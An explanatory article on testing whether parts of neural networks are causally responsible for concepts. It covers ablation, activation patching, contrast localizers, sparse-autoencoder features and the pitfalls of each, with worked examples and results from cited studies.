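# Testing whether part of a neural network is causally responsible for a concept: ablation, patching and amplification

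## Parts of a network, concepts, and what counts as causal evidence

Causal testing of neural network components tests whether a network relies on some internal part when it handles a given concept. It is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers often find parts whose activity rises and falls with something recognizable, such as the language of a text, an emotion or the name of a city. That alone does not show that the network uses the part, so experimenters change the part's activity and watch the output. They can switch the part off (ablation), replace its activity with activity from another input (activation patching), or increase its activity (amplification). Neuroscientists have long tested brains in much the same way, first by studying injuries and later by passing current through tissue, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

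### What an experimenter can change

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers works on these vectors in turn. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each one reads the stream and adds to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update of one layer as a plain sum:

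new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, each carrying information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and contains many neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. If the activation is 2 and the fixed vector is (1, 0, −3), the neuron adds (2, 0, −6). If we set the activation to zero, the neuron adds nothing, while every other neuron in that layer adds what it added before. Later layers then receive a slightly different stream, which is how the change reaches the output.

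A concept can be spread across several neurons, so researchers often look for it as a direction, a fixed vector in the space of possible activities. They take the strength of the current activity along that vector as the strength of the concept. One way to find many directions at once is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites activity as a sum of a few active directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times the width of the stream, according to Zhang and colleagues. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding the original activity closely and penalizes it for using much of the dictionary. Each learned direction is called an SAE feature. SAEs are useful because networks can store more features than they have neurons (superposition), so a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. However, the rebuilt activity never quite matches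 the original.

A unit is any part of a network that an experimenter can change on its own, such as an MLP neuron, one coordinate of the residual stream, an attention head or a learned feature.

### Making a concept testable

Testing whether part of a network is responsible for a concept such as grammatical number requires a set of inputs that contain the concept, preferably each matched with an input that differs only in that concept, and a behavior that depends on it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built such minimal pairs for 46 tasks. For subject-verb agreement, one input in a pair contains "the key" and the other "the keys", and the behavior is the choice between "is" and "are". For addition, one problem is 86 + 15 and the other is 86 + 16. A convenient measure of the behavior is the difference between the logits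 of the right and wrong continuations. A logit is the raw score the network gives a possible next token.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, spelled out what should follow if a network has a concept in a usable form. They generated images in 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a kind of outline. Removing "oval" from the internal representation should reduce the labeling of oval classes to chance without affecting the other classes. The layout and outline should also remain readable from the representation. In the networks they tested, the other concepts did remain readable, but a concept could be removed without the expected damage to the labels. However, Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each concept, so the removal may have been too weak.

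### Why tracking is only correlation

The most common evidence that a network holds a concept comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off the network's activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. An accurate probe shows that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Probing provides evidence for only the first of three conditions that, they note, philosophers usually set for representation: the activity must carry the information, it must influence behavior in a way that fits the task, and the system must be able to get the feature wrong.

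A unit's activity can track a concept without being causally responsible for it. The unit may respond to something that accompanies the concept, such as the vocabulary of a topic. Later layers may not use that activity or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, may cancel it. Similar cases occur in brains. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of brain stimulation, Cicmil and Krug (2015) mention neurons in visual cortex that respond consistently to certain mismatches between the two eyes' images, although those mismatches produce no coherent impression of depth.

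In language models, neurons that respond selectively to a concept may not produce it when activated. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, picked the single MLP neurons most selective for a concept and held their activity at a fixed value. The text got worse and the concept did not appear. Adding a direction spread over the whole residual stream was effective. The direction for Paris steered a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower, and the prose stayed fluent. Part of the neurons' measured selectivity was due to chance. In one representative model, a standard score for how well a neuron separates a concept from other inputs fell from about 6 on the examples used to pick the neurons to about 2 on new ones.

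*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for neurons that track the roles people and things play in a sentence. Deleting neurons selective for time expressions such as "yesterday" lowered the score on time by 2.4 to 4.9%. Deleting the "location" and "manner" neurons, which the same procedure had identified, had almost no effect, and deleting the "agent" neurons of the larger models improved performance. The experimenters fine-tuned the networks after each deletion, which could have let the networks relearn what they had lost, so the null results are weaker evidence against a causal role than they appear.

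### The dispute over selective units

An older and better-known case comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave every unit in three networks a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the responses of one filter across the image. They then clamped units to zero and measured how much worse the network did.

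If a network relied mainly on its selective units, removing a more selective unit should do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, an effect that came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a far larger photo collection, selective units were again no more important than others. Results were similar when the selectivity index was replaced with mutual information, which is also sensitive to units that carry a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for simpler features.

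Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They repeated the removals but measured the loss of accuracy in each class as well as overall. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15% and on youth hostels by 23%. The overall change is small because every class has the same number of test images, so a loss of 23 percentage points in one class moves the overall figure by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Selectivity was still a poor predictor of overall damage, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it predicted the damage to a unit's worst-hit class quite well. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit somewhat inflates the measured damage, but chance would not explain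 why the worst-hit classes so often matched what the unit responds to. For example, removing a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different behaviors. The number of units removed also matters. Removing the five most damaging units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, whereas removing random units had almost no effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, accept that removing one unit at a time can mislead, because a property that several units duplicate will survive the loss of any one of them. They also tested whether networks need to learn selective units by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. In one network, the penalty reduced average selectivity by 95% and accuracy by only about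 2%. However, a network that could have learned to work without selective units may still depend on the ones it has.

### The causal effect

All of these experiments estimate the same quantity. Let S be a set of units, v the value the experimenter gives them, and Y a number that measures the behavior. The causal effect is

effect(S, v) = average over inputs of [ Y(S set to v) − Y(untouched) ]

This rests on the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Researchers can run a network on the same input with and without the intervention, which gives an exact comparison that is impossible with a brain because an animal can't go through the same moment twice.

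Suppose the concept is plural number, Y is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and S is a set of 50 neurons set to zero. With invented numbers for four prompts:

| Prompt | Y, untouched | Y, S set to 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| The dogs | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| The letters | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| The boxes | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 |

The differences add up to −6.0, so the effect is −1.5, a drop of half from the untouched average of 3.0. If the experimenter had counted correct verbs instead, the effect would have been zero, because all four scores stay above zero and the network still prefers "are" every time. The value v also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their average activity did more damage than clamping them to zero. An effect is therefore specific to the units, the value they are clamped to, and the measure used.

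### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Units are necessary for a behavior if it fails without them, and sufficient if activating them alone produces it. Both terms have a long history in the study of the brain. In the nineteenth century the physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient with a speech defect and found damage in the left frontal cortex. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*, a review of modern methods, gives the rule that grew out of such work: silencing a circuit tests whether it is necessary, and activating it tests whether it is sufficient.

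Damage and stimulation give consistent evidence about the visual area MT, where most neurons respond to movement in a particular direction. Damage there impairs the perception of motion, according to *Auditory and Visual Motion Processing and Integration in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*. Cicmil and Krug describe stimulation experiments in which Salzman and colleagues trained monkeys to report which way a cloud of dots was moving. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed 10 microamperes into a cluster of MT neurons with a known preferred direction, and the monkeys reported that direction more often. At 80 microamperes the bias vanished and performance got worse. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimeter also abolished the bias. These results do not strictly show sufficiency, because the dots were on the screen throughout and the current only biased the monkeys' judgment.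 Many amplification results in language models have the same limitation.

A part can also be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* cites the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that memory retrieval does not need it, yet activating it can be enough to bring a memory back. Silencing a part may also have little effect even though the part normally contributes to the function. Two earlier studies had silenced the parietal area LIP in monkeys and found little or no effect on decisions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and found a large bias in decisions, which faded within a few hundred trials although the tissue stayed silent. They suspect that the earlier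 studies had missed many of the relevant neurons and that other neurons had made up for the loss.

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention affects the target concept more than other concepts and general ability. A large effect without specificity is weak evidence, because an ablation that garbles all output will also lower the score on plural verbs. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage to one region disrupts one task and spares another. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, explains that this pattern is weak evidence because one task may simply be easier than the other. The remedy is a double dissociation, which Damasceno credits to Hans-Lukas Teuber. Removing set A harms task A more than task B, and removing set B does the reverse, so a difference in difficulty cannot produce both results. The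 textbook example is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension.

Han and colleagues looked for this pattern in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest estimated causal importance, replaced their activity with their activity on the other member of the minimal pair, and measured accuracy on every other task.

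| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The dissociation holds in both directions for every domain, though it is much clearer for language than for physical or social reasoning. Some tasks within a domain are also closely related, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which improves the results in the middle column. A double dissociation does not prove that the network has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites classical studies in which distributed networks with no separable components produce this pattern.

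### The order of a full test

In a full test, the experimenter first chooses the inputs and the behavior to measure. They then run a localizer, a procedure that ranks units by how differently they respond to inputs with and without the concept, and take the top-ranked units as candidates. Ablating the candidates on fresh inputs tests necessity. Activation patching tests whether they carry the particular value of the concept, such as singular or plural. Patching is also the basic operation of causal abstraction, a formal way of comparing a network with a hypothetical algorithm. Amplification tests sufficiency. Before interpreting the results, the experimenter must estimate the coverage fraction, the share of the concept's units that the test reached. This can be small even when the intervened fraction, the share of all units changed, is large. The experimenter then checks for compensation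 by the rest of the network and for entanglement, where changing the units for one concept also changes another. Random sets of units of the same size and unrelated tasks serve as controls throughout. The experimenter makes a claim about the concept only after completing these steps.

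## Finding candidate units

Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Recording the stream after every layer gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Testing them one at a time would be slow, so experimenters first use a localizer to narrow them to a manageable set of candidates. Different localizers can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

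### The contrast localizer

To find the language areas of a person's brain, neuroscientists scan the person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words, and keep the places that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same materials on language models. They ran each model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, cutting both to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. After each layer, they recorded the magnitude of every unit's activity at the last token. They then ran a Welch t-test on each unit, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of values vary equally:

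t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity on sentences and on non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. With 240 inputs of each kind, t is about 6.6. The experimenters ranked all units by t and kept the top fraction. In Llama 3 8B, the top 1% is 1,310 units.

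They then removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models. As a control, they removed the same number of units at random from the remainder. Two grammar tests and one broader test of language understanding measured the damage. Averaged over the ten models and three tests, the scores were:

| Share of units removed | Score, language-selective units removed | Score, random units removed |
|---|---|---|
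| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

When 0.125% of units were removed, Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 0.8 for language-selective units and 0.1 for random units. A value of 0.8 is considered large. The effect varied widely between models. Removing 46 units from Gemma 2B lowered its score from 69.7 to 45.4, while removing 163 from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score only from 77.1 to 75.4. None of the five models shown could finish "The quick brown fox" after 1% of the language-selective units were removed.

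These results are good evidence that the models depend on the units, but weaker evidence that the units are specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the units left the models unable to do any task presented in words. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic.

### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed localizers for two other brain networks. To find the counterpart of the multiple demand network, which is active during hard problems of many kinds, they compared 100 hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with 100 easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). For the theory-of-mind network, which is active when people think about what others believe, they compared 10 false-belief stories, in which a character is mistaken about something, with 10 false-photograph stories, in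 which a photograph, map or sign is out of date. For both localizers they averaged activity over all tokens, removed the top 1% of units, and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems or on questions about where a character thinks an object is.

Only three of ten models showed evidence of specialized units for reasoning, and four showed it for theory of mind. Removing the arithmetic units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its mathematics score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units raised it slightly. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing either set lowered the score by about nine points. On false-belief questions, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.0% to 64.5% without its theory-of-mind units and to 76.6% without random ones. Qwen2.5-3B showed the opposite pattern, falling from 81.8% to 77.1% without its theory-of-mind units and to 46.9% without random ones.

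Some of these drops may not involve beliefs. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 50.7% to 17.8% after either removal, while its accuracy on true-belief questions, where the character saw the object move, rose from 86% to at least 97%. The ablation may have pushed Phi toward always naming the object's real location, which is the right answer to true-belief questions and the wrong answer to false-belief questions.

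### A larger test with worse results

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning and theory-of-mind experiments on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same localizers, with 100 sums or 10 stories on each side of the contrast. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing two control groups, a random 1% of units (drawn 15 times per model) and the bottom 1% of the ranking, which they describe as the least active units. They measured the damage on three sets of false-belief questions and three sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, two of which included images.

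Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On the text-only mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing either the top or the random ones. On all three sets of false-belief questions, removing the units found with arithmetic lowered accuracy more than removing the units found with false-belief stories. If the two localizers had isolated separate abilities, the opposite should have happened.

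One likely cause is the small number of stories. The unit in the earlier example had a t of 6.6 with 240 inputs on each side, but would have a t of only about 1.3 with 10 on each side. With samples this small, about 1% of irrelevant units will exceed a t of 2.55 by chance, and 1% of the units in Llama 3 8B is 1,310, as many as the localizer keeps. A moderately selective unit would therefore rank below many irrelevant ones. But the arithmetic localizer used 100 problems on each side and did no better, so there must be other causes.

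A contrast finds units whose activity differs between two sets of inputs, but the intended concept may not be what causes the difference. In this localizer, hard sums contain longer numbers than easy sums, so units that recognize three-digit numbers will score well. Units that hard and easy sums need equally will not. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. For theory of mind, they suggest adding a second contrast from brain research, which compares 48 stories about pain with 48 versions without it, and keeping only the units that both contrasts select.

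The theory-of-mind contrast also seems to produce small differences. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports selectivity for similar contrasts in a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. Selectivity, measured as d′ (the gap between two averages relative to the spread), was 1.39 for language, 0.54 for demanding mathematics and 0.15 for theory of mind. All three were statistically significant, so a significant result alone is weak evidence that the chosen units are highly selective.

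The bottom 1% of units may well take part in arithmetic too. The ranking runs from the most positive t to the most negative, so units that respond equally to hard and easy sums are in the middle, and those at the bottom should be the ones that respond more to easy sums. The published formula also compares raw activity, not its magnitude, and a coordinate of the residual stream can be negative. A unit that averages −1 on easy sums and −3 on hard ones therefore gets a negative t, even though it responds more strongly to the hard ones. This could explain why removing the "least active" units did so much damage.

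Jamaa and colleagues also question the choice of unit. They recorded only the output of each layer, but reasoning may depend on activity inside the layers. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, the concept shifts each coordinate by only 1/64 of its strength, so testing one coordinate at a time can also miss it.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) fixed several of these problems in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They generated 100 stories per condition, modeled on four kinds of brain-imaging experiment, and tested 20 language models. Their control units were those with t closest to zero. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, only 0.06 more than removing the controls did. Removing units that showed no preference therefore produced a drop about three quarters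 as large. The excess came mainly from the stories about beliefs and those about economic games. Removing the theory-of-mind units also hurt entity tracking (following which object is where) about as much as it hurt theory of mind. Larger story sets and better controls do reveal an effect, but the units may support something more general than reasoning about minds.

### Other ways to rank units

Other rankings use the unit's estimated effect on the output, its usefulness to a classifier, or its consistency across prompts.

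| Ranking | What it measures | What it favors | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (t-test) | Difference in activity between inputs with and without the concept | Units that respond to any regular difference between the two sets | Units that both sets need equally |
| Gradient × activation | Estimated change in the network's error if the unit were zero | Units that affect the output, including general-purpose ones | Units whose work others duplicate |
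| Sparse probe | Usefulness for reading the concept off the activity | A few units that complement each other | Near-copies of units already chosen |
| Stability across prompts | A strong and steady response to the concept | Units that respond in every context | Units that respond only in some contexts |
| Input score (SAE features) | Match between the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it points to | Detectors of particular words, mostly in early layers | Features that mainly shape the output |
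| Output score (SAE features) | Rise in the probability of those tokens when the feature is amplified | Features that promote particular words, mostly in late layers | Features that do intermediate work |

Gradient × activation is a quick approximation to ablation. The gradient shows how fast the network's error on the next token changes as the unit's activity changes. If the activity is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, setting the unit to zero should raise the error by about 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every unit. The estimate assumes that the error changes linearly as the activity falls to zero, which is often untrue for large changes.

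Wu and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on how strongly neurons fire for each language. They removed the top-ranked neurons for Chinese or English and measured the damage on new sentences. With gradient × activation, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5. With the firing-strength ranking, which they tried on nine models, the effect was significant in seven for Chinese and seven for English. Someone using only the gradient ranking might have concluded that most models have separable neurons for Chinese but not for English.

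The formula used to measure selectivity can determine which kinds of neurons a search finds. Wu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the size of a number. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, every top neuron's activation rose or fell steadily with it, because a neuron that peaks at 20, for example, has a weak linear correlation. When they used a ranking that allowed for curved responses, they found that every model had neurons that peak at a particular number.

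Integrated gradients reduce the straight-line problem by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the unit's actual activity. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) used ten such points to find neurons in Llama 3 8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For each word class, the study kept the 100 neurons in each layer that were most often influential. It then used a chi-squared test to discard neurons that were influential about equally often for all four classes, given how common each class was. This left 5,228 neurons, about 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the word class of the predicted next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons.

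Only the chosen neurons had already passed a test of general influence, which weakens their comparison with the random ones. Equally influential neurons that failed the chi-squared test would have been a better control. The experimenters also disabled the neurons for all four classes together, so the result can't show that the noun neurons matter especially for nouns.

Probes rank units by the weight a classifier gives them. Training a sparse probe penalizes each weight it uses, so when several neurons carry the same information, the probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), such a probe picked out five neurons in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, that track how reliable the model's answers are. Ablating any one of them, or forcing its activity to +100 or −100, did not change accuracy. Ablating all five lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points,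 or four questions out of 200. The five neurons may matter little, or the probe may have left out other neurons that carry the same information.

To find neurons that respond to a particular person or place, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron by dividing the square of its average activity by its standard deviation across prompts about that person or place.

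### Features that detect and features that act

As with neurons, the inputs that activate an SAE feature may be a poor guide to its effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first applied the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the network uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and took the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are among those 20.

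For the output score, they ran the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplified the feature. They then took the best-ranked of its 20 tokens and calculated

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. If amplification moves a token from almost no probability to the top rank with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

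Among 100 randomly chosen features per layer, high input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both, and few features scored high on both. One feature that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did not produce the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A feature associated with "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

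Filtering by output score improved steering (amplifying a feature to bring its concept into the text). Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each generated text. The average rose from 0.5 or 0.6 without a filter to between 1.1 and 1.4 with a strict one. This test is partly circular, since the output score already measures whether amplification promotes those tokens. On an independent benchmark, which avoids this problem and also rates fluency and relevance to the instruction, filtering raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to lower scores from earlier work. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

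An experimenter who plans to amplify a feature should therefore rank features by their effect on the output. For ablation, a low output score is a poor reason to discard a feature, because a feature in the middle layers may contribute to a concept through later layers without promoting any particular word.

### Separate data for choosing and testing

When many thousands of units are ranked, some will score highly by chance. Their scores will fall on new data, as happened with the concept neurons of Wu and colleagues. Similarly, if a gradient ranking picks units that matter for the particular words in the ranking examples, measuring ablation damage on those same examples would exaggerate it. Ranking units, choosing settings such as the number of units to remove, and measuring the effect should each use a separate part of the data.

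A random split may not be enough if a program generated all the sentences from a few templates. Both parts will then share names and phrasing, so units that respond to the templates will pass. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a harder test. They chose units with one kind of material and measured the damage on benchmarks that other researchers had built for other purposes.

The experimenter should also check that the ranking picks the same units each time. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, did this for 67 grammatical phenomena, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each. They split the pairs in half, ran the localizer on each half, and counted how many of the top 1% of units appeared in both lists. Two random sets of 1,310 units from 131,072 would share about 13, or 1%. A much higher overlap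 could still come from units that stand out on any input because their activity is unusually large or variable. To test for this, they took only grammatical sentences, labeled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer again. The overlap was 1.03%, about the level expected by chance, compared with 63 to 95% with the real labels.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a looser check. They chose units with 90% of their stories, tested whether the activity of those units still differed between conditions on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times. Most of their localizers passed in at least eight of the ten rounds. However, a localizer can pass this check even if it picks quite different units each time, as long as the activity of each set differs between conditions.

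High overlap does not rule out a confound, because a confounding difference present throughout the dataset will lead both halves to the same wrong units. Overlap is also a poor guide to causal importance. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the localizer picked the units for a phenomenon and how much removing those units reduced accuracy.

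## Ablation: switching the units off

Ablating the candidate units tests whether they are necessary. But a transformer has no "off" value for a unit, so the experimenter has to choose a value to replace the unit's activation. Any reasonable choice gives much the same result for some units, but others look essential or irrelevant depending on the value used.

### What to put in a unit's place

Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular, and that the test set has equal numbers of each. The neuron then supplies a constant 5, its mean, on every input, plus a variation of 1 up or down that carries the information about grammatical number. Zeroing the neuron removes both the constant and the variation, while setting it to its mean removes only the variation.

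In the table, a(x) is the unit's activity on input x.

| Replacement | New value | Question it answers | Average squared change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the behavior need anything the unit supplies? | 26 |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over a dataset | Does it need the unit's variation across that dataset? | 1 |
| Resample | a(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | Does it need the unit to match the current input? | 2 |
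| Counterfactual | a(x*) for a matched input x* that differs in the concept | Does it need this particular value of the concept? | 4 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How much damage is unavoidable once the unit's information is gone? | Depends on the network |

Zeroing changes the activity by 6 or by 4, so the average squared change is 26. Mean ablation always changes it by 1, so its average squared change is 1. The difference of 25 is the square of the constant 5, which holds no information about whether the subject is plural. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change is μ² + σ² for zeroing, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling. Zero and mean ablation are therefore almost the same operation for a unit that averages close to zero.

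Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method a total ablation if the new value is independent of the current input. This includes zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, which is a form of activation patching. The matched input shares most of its words with the original, so the new value may still contain useful information about the original.

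Zeroing is the simplest method, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most mattered little. Zero is also a natural value for some units, such as the SAE features that Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, where only about 100 of some 16,000 features are active on a typical token. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back unchanged, so that the ablation removed only the feature's contribution. Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can give it a value it never normally takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5. This may be why Morcos and colleagues did more damage by setting units to their mean than by setting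 them to zero.

### Directions and weights

To remove a direction, let h be the residual stream at one token position and d a vector of length 1. The dot product h·d is the strength of the stream along d, and the ablated stream is

h′ = h − (h·d)d

If h = (5, 10) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h·d = 11 and h′ = (5, 10) − (6.6, 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along d. The part of h perpendicular to d is unchanged. The vector d must have length 1. If it were twice as long, the formula would subtract four times the component and leave it three times as strong in the opposite direction, which is amplification with a negative factor.

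This formula is a zero ablation of the strength along d, so it also removes any constant component along d. Adding md to the result, where m is the average of h·d over a dataset, turns it into a mean ablation. The two differ whenever m is far from zero.

All of these methods change activity while the network runs and leave its weights alone. An experimenter can also zero a neuron's weights, which come in two sets that Zhang and colleagues call key and value weights. The key weights k determine the neuron's activity, φ(k·z), from its input z, where φ is a fixed function. The neuron's output is this activity times the value weights v. Zeroing v has exactly the same effect as zeroing the activity on every input and at every position. Zeroing k sets the activity to φ(0), so it has the same effect only if φ(0) is 0. This is true for GELU, a common choice of φ, but φ(0) is 0.5 for a sigmoid, so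 a sigmoid neuron would still add half of v everywhere.

Weight edits are less flexible. An experimenter can imitate mean ablation by zeroing v and adding the constant 5v to the layer's output, but can't draw a different value for each input or leave some token positions unchanged. A coordinate of the residual stream has no weights of its own, because every layer writes to it. Removing a direction d through the weights means replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream with W − d(dᵀW), so that nothing can write along d.

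### How an unnatural value imitates necessity

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can harm performance. In deletion, later layers lose information they needed. In spoofing, the new value supplies false information. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or later layers may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion is evidence that the network needs the information the unit carries.

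Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, 3.5 − a), where a is the activity of the example neuron. Since a never falls below 4, the later neuron is always silent. If the experimenter zeroes the first neuron, the later one fires at 3.5 on every input and adds a vector that the following layers never normally receive from it. The network may then choose the wrong verb even if no later layer reads grammatical number from the first neuron. Setting the first neuron to its mean of 5 instead keeps the later one silent. Zeroing can also change the length of the stream vector by removing a large constant. Because the network rescales the stream before each layer, this changes the scale of everything else in it.

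Natural values can mislead too. If resampling sets this neuron's activation to 4 on a plural sentence, the neuron signals a singular subject while other units still signal a plural one.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the unit fixed at a, and L is a loss that grows as the two predictions diverge. No total ablation can do less damage than fixing the unit at a*. If a method draws the unit's value at random, its average loss is an average of the losses from fixing the unit at each of those values, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing, because both methods delete all of the unit's information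 about the input.

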